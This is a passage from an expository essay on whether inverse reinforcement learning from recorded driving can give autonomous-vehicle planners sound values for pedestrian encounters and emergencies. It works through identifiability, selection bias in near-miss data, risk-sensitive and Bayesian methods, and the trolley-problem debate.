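Even the softer version assumes that each party knows roughly how the other will behave, which is doubtful in a near miss. Many near misses presumably happen because one person didn't see the other, and IRL would wrongly infer from a driver's inattention that the driver gives pedestrians low priority.

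### Pedestrian models with written rewards

*Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory* models drivers and pedestrians from psychological assumptions instead of using IRL. For example, it assumes that people adjust their speed in separate steps and choose each step by estimating its value. Two pedestrian models from 2026 also don't use IRL. Their designers wrote the reward by hand and trained the simulated pedestrian with ordinary reinforcement learning.

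In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) produce much of their simulated pedestrian's human-like behaviour by giving it human limits. The pedestrian sees only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, misjudges distances, reconsiders every 0.3 seconds, and starts to move about 0.35 seconds after deciding. It can stop, walk, run or step back. They trained it in CARLA, a driving simulator, with traffic that never deliberately yielded to pedestrians.

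The trained pedestrian generally reproduced the direction of ten effects known from studies of real people. For example, it hesitated more in dense traffic, accepted smaller gaps after a long wait, and sometimes retreated after stepping out. The sizes of the effects did not always match, and for several the researchers checked only the direction. The pedestrian learned to run and step back without any recordings of near misses, which is useful when such recordings are scarce.

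Pu and colleagues' pedestrian depends more on data. It trains on their Argoverse 2 encounters with the vehicle replayed from the recording, and at most steps its reward is higher the more closely it matches the real pedestrian's movement. This is closer to copying than to describing what pedestrians want. The written parts of the two rewards are as follows:

| Event | Pu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
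|---|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +100 | +40 |
| Collision | −200 | −120 |
| Vehicle within 3 metres | No separate term | −3 |
| Each second that passes | No separate term | −0.2 |

Considering only the first two rows, the expected reward of crossing stays above zero until the chance of a collision reaches 33% in Pu and colleagues' model and 25% in Wang and colleagues'. Real pedestrians wouldn't accept such a high risk, but the simulated ones can still behave sensibly because waiting for a better gap usually earns more reward than crossing at once. The reward values are settings that help produce realistic movement, and they shouldn't be read as estimates of how much people value their lives. Neither should an inferred reward, even though it comes from data.

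Pu and colleagues report that pedestrians reacted faster to the sensor-carrying car than to other vehicles and crossed more slowly in front of it. The sensor car also had fewer conflicts in encounters generated by their models. They attribute these differences to the type of vehicle. But if the sensor car approached crossings more gently, pedestrians may have been responding to the driving rather than to the equipment on the roof. Replaying the vehicle's path can't distinguish between these explanations.

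### From predicting near misses to preventing injuries

A vehicle could use any of these models to predict what a pedestrian will do next, and developers can use them to generate test scenarios. In Nasernejad's single-agent model, the inferred reward is the pedestrian's, so a car can't plan with it as its own objective. The multi-agent model also infers a reward for the driver, but the Shanghai studies tested how well the model reproduced recorded behaviour. They did not use the driver's reward in a vehicle's planner and measure how many people were hurt.

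Nasernejad wanted a simulator in which engineers could assess a street design before building it, so the simulated drivers should leave pedestrians as little time as real drivers do. The same accuracy would be a defect in an autonomous car's planner, because if the drivers in the data cleared pedestrians by 0.8 seconds, a car that imitated them perfectly would do so too.

The way researchers select near misses makes this worse. Of 100 drivers who behave according to the weights in the crosswalk example, where one unit of proximity counts as much as 4 seconds of delay, about 57 stop, 35 slow and pass, and 8 keep their speed. A near-miss filter might keep every encounter in which the car passed but drop four out of five stops because the car halted well short of the pedestrian. The weights that fit the remaining encounters would be about 1.3 for delay and 2.8 for proximity, so one unit of proximity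 would count as much as only about 2 seconds of delay. The drivers' inferred priority for pedestrians would almost halve, although their behaviour had not changed. Too low a weight on avoiding others can lead to collisions, as in Siebinga and colleagues' motorway simulations, where some simulated drivers ran into the vehicle ahead.

Most recorded near misses ended without a collision, so a model learns mainly from evasive actions that worked. Suppose that late swerves avoid a collision 90% of the time and early braking does so 99% of the time. If researchers collect only the encounters without a collision, both manoeuvres appear to succeed every time. Those recordings would give a planner no basis for preferring early braking, even though late swerves would cause ten times as many collisions.

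## Why ordinary driving does not settle what to do in an emergency

Recordings of near misses are scarce and skewed, so most of what a planner can learn from human drivers comes from trips on which nobody was in danger. To rely on an inferred objective in an emergency, a developer needs an argument that leads from those trips to the dangerous moment:

1. Drivers act on a stable reward, the same in an emergency as on the way to work.
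2. Ordinary driving reveals that reward.
3. The inferred reward still holds when the situation changes.
4. A planner that maximises it will therefore choose the right action in an emergency.

The word "right" also assumes that drivers' priorities are morally acceptable, which is a separate question.

Economists rely on a similar argument. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare IRL with its counterpart in economics and give Denmark's tax on new cars as an example. The tax has long been one of the world's highest, but it had varied little, so past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated people's preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the high tax, then calculated what people would do under other rates. But a tax changes the price of a car, which people weigh whenever they buy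 one, whereas most drivers have never had to weigh their own injury against a stranger's.

### What recordings leave open

Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which ones do for drivers who follow the maximum-entropy model. They assumed the researcher knows the probability of every action in every state, which is more than any dataset provides.

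The Athens team fitted a model with 12 states and five actions to a car near a pedestrian. If each combination of state and action has its own reward, a model of that size has 60 unknown numbers. The probabilities of the five actions in a state add up to 1, so the researcher learns only four independent numbers per state, or 48 in all. However much data the researcher collects, 12 numbers remain undetermined, one for each state.

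The free numbers are the values of the states, where the value v(s) is the total reward the driver expects from state *s* onwards. Cao and colleagues proved that for any choice of these values, exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ × (expected value of the next state) + v(s).

Here π(a | s) is the observed probability of the action, γ is the discount on later rewards, and λ measures how random the driver's choices are. We can infer from recordings how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from its immediate reward and how much from rewards the driver expects later.

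Suppose a driver approaching a pedestrian brakes 80% of the time and drives past 20% of the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Let the value of being behind the crossing be 0. Three possible values for having got past it give three different rewards, all of which predict 80% braking:

| Value of being past the crossing | Immediate advantage of braking | Probability of braking if both actions lead to the same place |
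|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10.39 | More than 0.999 |
| −10 | −7.61 | 0.0005 |

In the second row, the driver strongly dislikes passing close to a pedestrian but strongly wants to reach the other side. In the third, the driver somewhat likes passing but strongly dislikes what comes afterwards. The last column shows what happens if roadworks funnel the car into the same queue whether it brakes or not. Both actions then lead to the same later reward, so only the immediate reward affects the choice, and the three reward functions give different predictions.

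Different reward functions can fit the same driving data equally well, but this ambiguity hardly matters for everyday planning. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity is a problem only if rewards that fit equally well lead to different results when used. They prove that, as long as the environment stays the same, the rewards that fit a maximum-entropy demonstrator also agree on the best policy. Good performance in familiar traffic is therefore weak evidence about emergencies, where those rewards may disagree.

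Cao and colleagues show that researchers can determine a reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour, by observing people with that reward in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences. Dry and icy roads might serve as two such environments. But the reward must be identical in both, and if the environments are too alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour can become large errors in the reward.

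Even observing drivers in two environments gives no information about states that nobody reaches in either of them. A maximum-entropy driver gives every action some probability, so an infinitely long recording would eventually include swerves into walls, but real recordings are far too short for that.

### A weight that cancels out

The maximum-entropy model learns a weight by comparing candidates that differ in the corresponding feature. Suppose the designer adds a feature for injury to the car's occupant to the crosswalk example. At ordinary speeds, stopping, slowing and driving on all leave the occupant equally safe, so the feature has the same value, *k*, for all three. If its weight is *w*, the formula becomes

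P(trajectory) = exp(−other costs) × exp(−wk) ÷ (sum of exp(−other costs) × exp(−wk)).

The factor exp(−*wk*) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the probabilities stay at 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 whether *w* is 0 or 1,000. The gradient is also zero, because the expected amount of the feature always equals the demonstrated amount. Training therefore leaves the weight at its starting value, or shrinks it to zero if the method also penalises large weights, as Huang and colleagues' does. With a weight of zero, the finished score ignores injury to the occupant, although no driver in the data behaved as if such injury did not matter.

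Now suppose a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop. Braking leaves the pedestrian with a harm of 0.3 and the occupant with 0. Swerving into a barrier leaves the pedestrian with 0 and the occupant with 0.2. One can read these figures as probabilities of serious injury. Braking costs 0.3 times the pedestrian's weight and swerving costs 0.2 times the occupant's, so braking costs less only if the occupant's weight is more than 1.5 times the pedestrian's. With a pedestrian weight of 10, the results are:

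| Occupant's weight | Cost of braking | Cost of swerving | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 3 | 6 | 0.95 |

The weights in all four rows fit the ordinary recordings equally well. A planner with the first row's weights would nearly always swerve because no occupant was at risk in the training data, though an observer might mistake this for altruism.

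A designer could avoid the zero by using a single feature for total harm, whoever suffers it. The car would then swerve, because 0.2 is less than 0.3. That answer may be defensible, but it comes from the designer's decision to use one feature, which fixes the ratio of the two weights at 1 before the learner receives any driving data.

One might object that ordinary driving does put occupants at slight risk. A driver who brakes hard for a pedestrian may be hit from behind. Suppose hard braking raises the driver's risk of serious injury by 1 in 100,000 and lowers the pedestrian's by 1 in 50,000. If drivers brake anyway, they can't value their own safety at more than twice the pedestrian's, and enough such choices would narrow the range of possible ratios further.

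The objection is correct in principle, so something can be inferred about the weight. But the limit on the ratio rises from 2 to 4 if the true risk of a rear-end injury was half the assumed figure, and falls to 1 if the benefit to the pedestrian was half the assumed figure. The critical value of 1.5 lies between those limits, so the designer needs to know both tiny risks to well within a factor of two. It is hard to see how a recording could provide that precision. The drivers would also need to have judged the risks correctly, since they acted on the risks they perceived. Near misses are a partial remedy because they involve larger risks that are easier to measure.

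### What a surprised driver's response reveals

The claim that drivers act on a stable reward assumes that they have both stable preferences and time to act on them. In *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), a review of braking studies, Marc Green estimated that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to reach the brake pedal after an expected signal and about 1.5 seconds after a surprise, such as somebody stepping into the road.

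At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds a surprised driver takes to start braking. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, that driver hits them before braking, while a driver who was expecting trouble starts braking with about five metres left. The recording of the surprised driver shows a car that kept its speed. If the learning algorithm treats this as the driver's choice, it lowers the penalty for coming close to pedestrians. In the crosswalk example, a single recording of a car that keeps its speed reduces the proximity weight from 2 to 1.85 in one step.

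Researchers would need each driver's reaction time to leave out the period before the driver could respond to the pedestrian, but recordings from outside the car don't show it. If they left out the first 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian appeared, they would lose 0.8 seconds of real choices by a driver who reacted in 0.7 seconds. If they left out only 0.7 seconds, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would appear to have chosen what the car did in the other 0.8. Some recorded drivers who did not slow down for a crossing pedestrian may have judged that the pedestrian would be clear in time, and others may not have noticed anybody.

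Habit causes a similar problem once the driver does respond. Lisa Adams reviewed research on obstacle avoidance in 1994 and found that drivers tend to brake rather than steer, even in emergencies where steering would work better. Suppose 80% of surprised drivers brake instead of swerving into the barrier to avoid the pedestrian. With the harms known and the pedestrian's weight fixed at 10, the learner's best fit for the occupant's weight is about 22, as if drivers valued themselves more than twice as highly as the pedestrian. But those drivers could have braked out of habit, because they had braked thousands of times before and almost never swerved.

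Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that different preferences can produce the same behaviour. Behaviour results from preferences combined with a way of acting on them, which they call a planner, and an observer cannot see the two separately. The 80% who brake could be competent drivers who put themselves first, drivers who act out of habit whatever their preferences, or even drivers who want to protect the pedestrian and systematically do the opposite of what they want.

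The last explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple theories does not rule it out, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. Researchers therefore need something besides the recordings to specify how people fall short of their own aims. Standard IRL assumes that people make near-optimal choices with random errors.

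This result is less discouraging for driving than it sounds, because psychologists can measure some human limits, such as reaction time, without knowing what people value. Researchers who include a realistic reaction delay in their model will at least avoid mistaking slow reactions for indifference. Attention is harder to measure because a driver may look towards a pedestrian without taking them into account.

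### Overlooking the ice or liking it

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tried to infer attention from driving. In their model, a driver plans with a mental picture of the scene that contains only some of its objects. Including each additional object takes mental effort, so a sensible driver includes only those that affect the plan. The driver may also have a bias, such as a tendency to overlook ice, and the researchers estimate which biases make the recorded driving most probable.

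They first tested whether ordinary IRL would work without any of this. On a small grid, a simulated car gained 100 points for reaching its goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carried no penalty of its own, but the car had a 0.4 probability of slipping sideways on it. The simulated driver tended to overlook ice and so drove across it.

Banerjee and colleagues made the task easy for IRL by supplying the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars. IRL only had to infer an additional reward for driving on ice, the driver's randomness and how much the driver discounted the future. Even so, the resulting policy was noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, but the learned policy crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. No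 reward that IRL could assign to ice properly reproduced the behavior of a driver who hadn't taken the ice into account.

The attention-aware method did better. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered biases about ice and cones well but biases about parked cars poorly. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias rarely affected what they did. If this carries over to people, a tendency to overlook pedestrians could be hard to detect in ordinary driving for the same reason, and would show only when something else was taking up the driver's attention.

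Banerjee and colleagues then used ten busy scenes from the Waymo recordings, with 215 simulated drivers and about 12 minutes of driving each. The method reliably recovered three biases in how the drivers accounted for other vehicles' directions and possible collisions. It has not been validated on human driving.

Attention-aware planning only partly repairs the claim that the reward is stable. It assumes that the simulated driver forms a picture of the scene at the start and never updates it, so the model can't yet represent a driver who suddenly notices a child. It also infers attention from a known reward, whereas IRL needs information about attention to infer the reward. Banerjee and colleagues suggest inferring both together, but this brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unless one of them is measured independently, for example by eye tracking.

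### Drivers who plan for the worst

Standard IRL also assumes that drivers minimise their average cost, but many people are more cautious than that. Suppose following the car ahead closely costs 10 if that car brakes, which has a probability of 0.3, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3. Hanging back always costs 4 in lost time, so a driver who minimises average cost follows closely. A cautious driver might instead minimise the average over the worst half of the possibilities. For following closely, that half contains the 0.3 probability of a cost of 10 and a 0.2 probability of no cost, so its average is 6. Hanging back still costs 4, so the cautious driver hangs back.

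This average over the worst cases is called *conditional value-at-risk*. An IRL method that ignores it can fit the cautious driver's behavior only by raising the cost of the incident from 10 to more than 13.3. The mistake doesn't show in ordinary traffic. But if the planner has to choose between that incident and an alternative that costs 12, and both outcomes are certain, it will pick the alternative, although the driver would have accepted the incident.

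In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) inferred both drivers' cost functions and their attitudes to risk. Ten people in a driving simulator followed another car as closely as they dared. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead randomly accelerated, slowed, changed lane or did nothing. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. Each practised for about a minute, then drove for one minute to train the model and another to test it.

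Some participants stayed just behind the lead car, while others left plenty of room. For one very cautious participant, who stayed about six car lengths back on average, the risk-sensitive model's predictions were about 22% better than those of standard maximum-entropy IRL, although the standard model predicted clearly better on four of the 51 test segments. The risk attitude inferred for this participant gave extra weight to the possibility that the lead car would slow down, which matches how this person drove.

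A minute of simulated driving can reveal quite a lot about a driver's caution. Describing that caution separately from the reward also strengthens the claim that drivers act on a stable reward. But nobody in the simulator could be hurt, and the task involved no pedestrians. A model of caution towards a car ahead has no term for dividing risk between two people.

It is also hard to separate a driver's costs from their caution. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues presented an earlier version of the method in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*. They showed that if the costs are known, each observed choice rules out some possible attitudes to risk. In a small mathematical example, about 20 choices were enough to estimate the attitude closely. When the costs are also unknown, the equations multiply cost weights by probabilities, so a driver who leaves a large gap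 could think a collision is likely or think it would be terrible.

### Taking the reward somewhere new

Driving behaviour depends on the probability of a collision multiplied by its penalty, which limits how far any inferred reward can be applied to other situations. Suppose that once in every 1,000 times a car passes a pedestrian at the kerb, the pedestrian steps out and the car hits them. One reward function subtracts 1 point for every pass, whatever happens. Another subtracts 1,000 points for a collision and nothing otherwise. Both subtract an average of 1 point per pass, so they predict the same driving.

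Now the pedestrian is a child running towards the road, with a 50% chance of ending up in front of the car. The average cost of driving on is still 1 under the first function but 500 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if a reward can depend on the outcome of an action, then wherever the outcome probabilities in the new environment differ from those in the old one, the average reward can take any value without contradicting the demonstrations.

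Designers can rule out some of this ambiguity by assuming, for instance, that hitting a pedestrian always carries the same penalty. They can then estimate that penalty from encounters where the chance of a pedestrian stepping out varied, provided the drivers noticed the variation. Skalse and colleagues' strongest result would no longer apply, but the answer in an emergency would depend on an assumption that designers hadn't tested against the data.

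*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in small random environments with 20 states and five actions. The reward was the same in all of them, but the actions had different consequences. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations in a set of ten environments, or in just one of them, and was then tested in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest shortfall from the expert's performance in any new environment, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, every environment was about equally unlike the others, and in the "mixed" sets, some were much more alike than others.

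| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen for information | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In these experiments, IRL trained in only one environment transferred slightly worse than cloning, even though transfer is the usual argument for IRL. It transferred better only when the demonstrations came from varied environments. The tasks were abstract puzzles without cars, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about driving, but the results are evidence against the idea that inferring a reward is enough to make it transferable.

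Villin and colleagues also proved that the shortfall in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that could not be learned from any of the training environments, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. The occupant's weight in the cancelling example is such an aspect. Another million miles of uneventful driving would make the estimates for delay and comfort more precise but would not help settle the choice between the pedestrian and the barrier.

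### Rules instead of weights

Weights learned in one situation may not suit another, because the trade-off can change. Some researchers therefore infer constraints, which are things the demonstrator never does. In 2020, Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry published a method for doing this with maximum-entropy IRL. The method starts with a known reward and searches for prohibitions that would make the recorded behavior much more probable.

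Suppose a model of drivers in a hurry predicts that 2% of them will mount the pavement to get round a queue. In 500 recordings, nobody does. If the model were right, the chance of that would be 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000. Adding the rule "never mount the pavement" explains the recordings far better than slightly adjusting the weight on delay.

A rule learned through constraint inference transfers well in one respect, because no amount of delay can outweigh it. Constraint inference therefore supports the claim that what a planner has learned still holds in new situations, at least while the planner can obey all the rules at once.

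By definition, a planner in an emergency can't avoid every risk. If it has learned never to endanger a pedestrian and never to leave the road, both braking and swerving break a rule. Choosing between them depends on which rule matters more, and that information was lost when rules replaced weights. Inferring absolute rules from ordinary driving is also doubtful. Drivers who never mount an empty pavement to save a minute might do it without hesitation to avoid a child, so their ordinary driving shows only that saving a minute wasn't reason enough.

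### A planner that knows what it hasn't learned

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every reward function under consideration rather than choosing one. It starts with initial probabilities, called the *prior*, and raises or lowers them according to how well each function predicts the demonstrations, which gives the *posterior*.

If a weight cancels, all its values predict the recordings equally well, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Suppose the pedestrian's weight is known to be 10 and the prior for the occupant's weight is uniform from 0 to 30. The probability that braking has the higher reward is 50% before training and still 50% after ten million ordinary trips. Using the posterior prevents a default value in the planner from being mistaken for a finding, but ordinary driving still does not reveal the reward.

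Until recently, Bayesian methods either worked only on very small problems or gave unreliable uncertainty estimates. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a faster method that estimates a distribution over the long-run value of each action and calculates the rewards from that. On 100 random grid worlds, its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90.1% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an earlier fast method, which was badly overconfident.

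Bajgar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated highway, where it reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods. All the methods needed at most three, so the task wasn't very demanding. This test measured how well the learned policy drove. They checked the accuracy of the uncertainties in the grid worlds, where they knew the true reward and could compute a nearly exact posterior. They also warn that their method learns its posterior only where it has data, and recommend adding trajectories from beyond the expert's own path.

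A planner that represents its uncertainty accurately must still choose what to do. A natural rule is to avoid options that might turn out very badly, again using conditional value-at-risk. In the grid worlds, planning this way barely changed the result in the worst 10% of cases (49.7 against 49.0, on a scale where 100 is optimal), and performance under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9.

In the emergency, the cautious rule has a more troubling effect, because gaps in the data determine whom it protects. Braking has a certain penalty of 3. Swerving has a penalty of anything from 0 to 6, with an average of 3, so a planner that uses averages rates the two equally. In the worst 10% of cases, the weight on the occupant averages 28.5 and the penalty for swerving averages 5.7, so the cautious planner brakes and leaves the pedestrian at risk. It does so only because the recordings contained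 more information about drivers' concern for pedestrians than about their concern for themselves. If the gap had been the other way round, the same rule would have protected the pedestrian.

### Asking about situations nobody has recorded

If ordinary driving can't reveal a weight, researchers can create situations that reveal it. In active IRL, the learner chooses what the expert demonstrates next. Villin and colleagues' method first tries each available environment in turn, then picks the one that would reveal the most about the unknown parts of the reward. In one of their tests, which used mazes, a variant that chose actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that worked through the mazes in order did with 100.

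It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered evenly over the open squares, so the learner inferred that none of those squares had a reward of its own. A scenario in which the usual goal is out of reach, such as an emergency, can therefore be very informative.

The questions are easy to design for the choice between the pedestrian and the barrier. Suppose the occupant's weight is between zero and three times the pedestrian's. The original choice, with harms of 0.3 and 0.2, shows whether the ratio of the occupant's weight to the pedestrian's is above or below 1.5. If the person brakes, the next scenario raises the pedestrian's harm to 0.45, which tests a ratio of 2.25. Each consistent answer halves the remaining range, so five answers would locate the ratio to within about 0.1. This reply addresses more directly than any other the claims that the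 data reveal the reward and that the reward still applies in an emergency, because the demonstrations now come from emergencies.

Someone who has thought about emergencies has to choose the questions, though. When Bajgar and colleagues tested active learning on a simulated lunar landing, their learner beat random selection by a wide margin, but it picked its starting points from 100 situations that the expert had already visited. A driving learner with the same limit would query the expert about crosswalks and merges but never about the barrier case.

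How people answer also matters. Villin and colleagues assume an expert who acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, and show that any further shortcomings in the expert add to the error. A volunteer in a driving simulator with one second to respond will have the same slow reactions and habit of braking as a driver on the road, but won't be in any real danger. Researchers could remove the problem of reaction time by giving the volunteer unlimited time to think, but the volunteer would then be giving a considered opinion about what a car should do, and the researchers would no longer be inferring it from how people drive.

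## Ethical trade-offs in emergencies and where their values could come from

*Ethical trade-offs* are choices that lower one person's risk of harm by raising another's. Developers need values for these trade-offs, and could take them from observed driving, quick decisions in a simulator, written principles, or opinions that volunteers form when they have time to think. Those opinions don't show how people drive, but they might still help a developer decide what a car should do.

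### Certain victims, uncertain risks and avoidable emergencies

In the starkest ethical trade-off, the car must hit one of two people, and who will die under each option is known in advance. Philosophers call this a *trolley case*, after a 1967 thought experiment by Philippa Foot. In it, the driver of a runaway trolley can let it kill five workers or steer it onto another track, where it will kill one.

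Real choices are more likely to involve uncertain outcomes. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) gives the example of a truck that suddenly appears in the path of a car carrying five passengers. If the car stays on course, it has a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, it has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 1.8 if the car stays on course and 0.01 if it swerves, but nobody is certain to die either way.

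Other apparent dilemmas result from poor driving. In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020) simulated a car that planned two seconds ahead. When two pedestrians stepped into its lane, it moved into the opposite lane, met an oncoming vehicle and hit a wall. When it planned one step further ahead, it found a safe path, although the calculation took 802 seconds instead of 60. A theory about whose life matters more would not have improved the first plan, because the car needed to plan further ahead to find the safe path.

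de Moura and colleagues define a dilemma as a situation in which every available action causes an accident. By that definition, a car that plans badly or has few manoeuvres to choose from will meet more dilemmas than a better one on the same road. A developer therefore has to ask whether the car should have been in that position at all before asking whom it should endanger.

### The dispute over trolley cases

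Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys*, a Brookings Institution essay, that trolley cases misdescribe how autonomous vehicles make decisions. A vehicle never has complete information about the road, so it works with probabilities. It also makes a long series of decisions, each based on predictions of what will happen next, whereas the trolley driver makes one decision with certain results.

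Training is a further problem because a learning system would have to practise trolley cases hundreds or thousands of times, and somebody would have to tell it which outcomes were right. Roff writes that "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help." She also thinks the trolley problem draws attention away from design choices that affect far more people, including which objectives engineers give the car and who gets access to the technology.

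Johannes Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), argues that the assumptions behind trolley cases conflict. The cases assume that a car is moving too fast to stop but still has enough control to choose whom it hits, although a car moving slowly enough to choose could probably stop.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) replies that a case can be informative even if it never happens. The ideal gas law helps predict how real gases behave, even though no real gas is ideal. Similarly, an invented case can isolate one morally relevant property of an action.

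One of Keeling's cases involves a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A car could brake and let the motorcyclist hit the crowd, or accelerate into the motorcyclist and deflect the skid, killing one person to save many. Keeling thinks braking is permissible. If he is right, minimising harm can't be the only thing that matters, because accelerating would cause less harm.

He also answers the point about uncertainty. Under the standard theory of risky choice, an action's expected utility is

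expected utility = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × utility of the outcome).

Uncertainty affects the probabilities, but somebody still has to decide what makes one outcome better than another, and trolley cases can help with that.

This is a good reply to the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant, but it covers only values attached to outcomes. Some moral principles concern the risks themselves, such as a limit on how much risk any one person may have to bear. A case whose outcomes are known for sure can't show what that limit should be.

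Lawlor avoids this by adding probabilities to the cases. He argues that the car facing the truck should not swerve, even though swerving would, on average, save 1.8 lives and lose 0.01. He considers the pavement a *safe space*, where others may not impose risks on a person to reduce casualties. He compares swerving to a surgeon exposing a healthy patient to a 1% risk of death, without consent, to save five others.

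Many readers will find that conclusion hard to accept for the truck, even if they accept it for the surgeon. Lawlor would allow a negligible risk to the pedestrian, meaning one well below 1%, but doesn't give the exact threshold that a planner needs.

Philosophers still disagree about the comparison, as Nyholm (2023) points out in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. But Roff and Keeling agree on more than their titles suggest, and neither gives numerical values for the trade-offs. Roff accepts that trolley cases have some value for thinking about moral questions. Keeling accepts that a car could not use an algorithm that takes trolley cases as its input, because the car won't know how many people are involved or how likely each is to survive.

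### From what drivers do to what a car may do

IRL would take the numbers from recorded driving. To justify this, a developer needs a moral argument as well as a statistical one:

1. Drivers commonly impose a certain risk on one person to spare another.
2. If drivers commonly impose a risk, it is permissible to impose it.
3. A car may do whatever a human driver may do.
4. The car may therefore impose the same risk.

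The second step is the weakest. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) illustrates the problem with a simulated shopper who wants a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to them. The shopper can pay for it or steal it, and loses 100 dollars if caught stealing. If the shopper keeps the trinket's value even when caught, stealing has an expected reward of 60 − 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught. Paying gives 30, so the shopper steals whenever *p* is below 0.3.

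IRL applied to this shopper would infer an objective that favours stealing. Likewise, IRL applied to drivers who ignore crosswalks where the police never check would infer that drivers need not yield to pedestrians there.

Arnold and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone leaves out much of what people use to judge an action, including the person's intention and reasons, the norm they followed and what they would have done in other circumstances. One person may call a nurse for somebody in pain while another holds their hand. Both follow the same norm, but a record of their actions shows different preferences. Similarly, a driver who brakes for a child and one who steers round the child may have the same priorities. After a collision, an investigator would want to know why the car acted as it did, and the fact that drivers in the data did something similar would be a poor explanation.

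The best defence of using observed driving starts from the fact that everyone who uses the roads imposes small risks on others and benefits from being allowed to do so. Most people are drivers on some days and pedestrians on others. If a practice is legal, widely known and roughly fair to both groups, it is reasonable evidence of which risks people accept. A car that follows it will also be easier for others to predict. Developers could first remove illegal driving from the recordings so that the car doesn't learn from it.

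I find no fault with this defence for decisions such as how much room to leave when passing a parked car.

 It is weaker for children and others who never drive, because they bear the risks without getting the same benefits.

The defence doesn't extend to emergencies, because drivers have no settled way of handling them that people could have accepted. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* that people rarely blame a driver for a bad choice made in a fraction of a second with incomplete information. But people can excuse the driver without approving of the choice. A developer can't use that excuse, having had months to think, and the software may make the same choice in millions of cars.

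None of the driving studies discussed so far used IRL to infer how people divide unavoidable harm. Arnold and colleagues describe a 2016 proposal that comes closer, in which Abel, MacGlashan and Littman treat ethical learning as inferring a hidden utility function. The three researchers tried it on two simple dilemmas, neither of which involved traffic.

### Choices in a simulator

Researchers can use virtual reality to safely observe how people choose between victims. Sütfeld and colleagues put participants in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. An obstacle drawn at random from objects, animals and people appeared in each of the two lanes, and the participant chose which to hit. Each participant made nine choices per condition, and the researchers pooled the choices of all participants.

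Sütfeld and colleagues compared three statistical models. One treated every pair of obstacles separately, one gave each obstacle a single value, and one gave a value only to each category of obstacle. The second model has the same formula as the maximum-entropy model of yielding, and the value of an obstacle is the penalty for hitting it. The study is therefore close to IRL for a single decision, although they call it logistic regression. They found that models with a one-dimensional "value of life" described the choices well.

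Severe time pressure made the choices less consistent. In the formula, a difference in value of 4 means that people spare the more valued obstacle 98% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%, so less consistent choices lead to smaller estimated differences. Fitting a model to the hurried choices could therefore make it appear that people value the obstacles more equally, when they may only have made more mistakes. Sütfeld and colleagues regard the inconsistency as an argument for letting algorithms decide.

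Related experiments suggest which factors affect people's choices:

- Faulhaber and colleagues (2019) also used virtual driving, with groups of different sizes and ages, people on pavements, and an option to sacrifice oneself. Participants mostly spared the larger number of people, and the other factors had limited influence.
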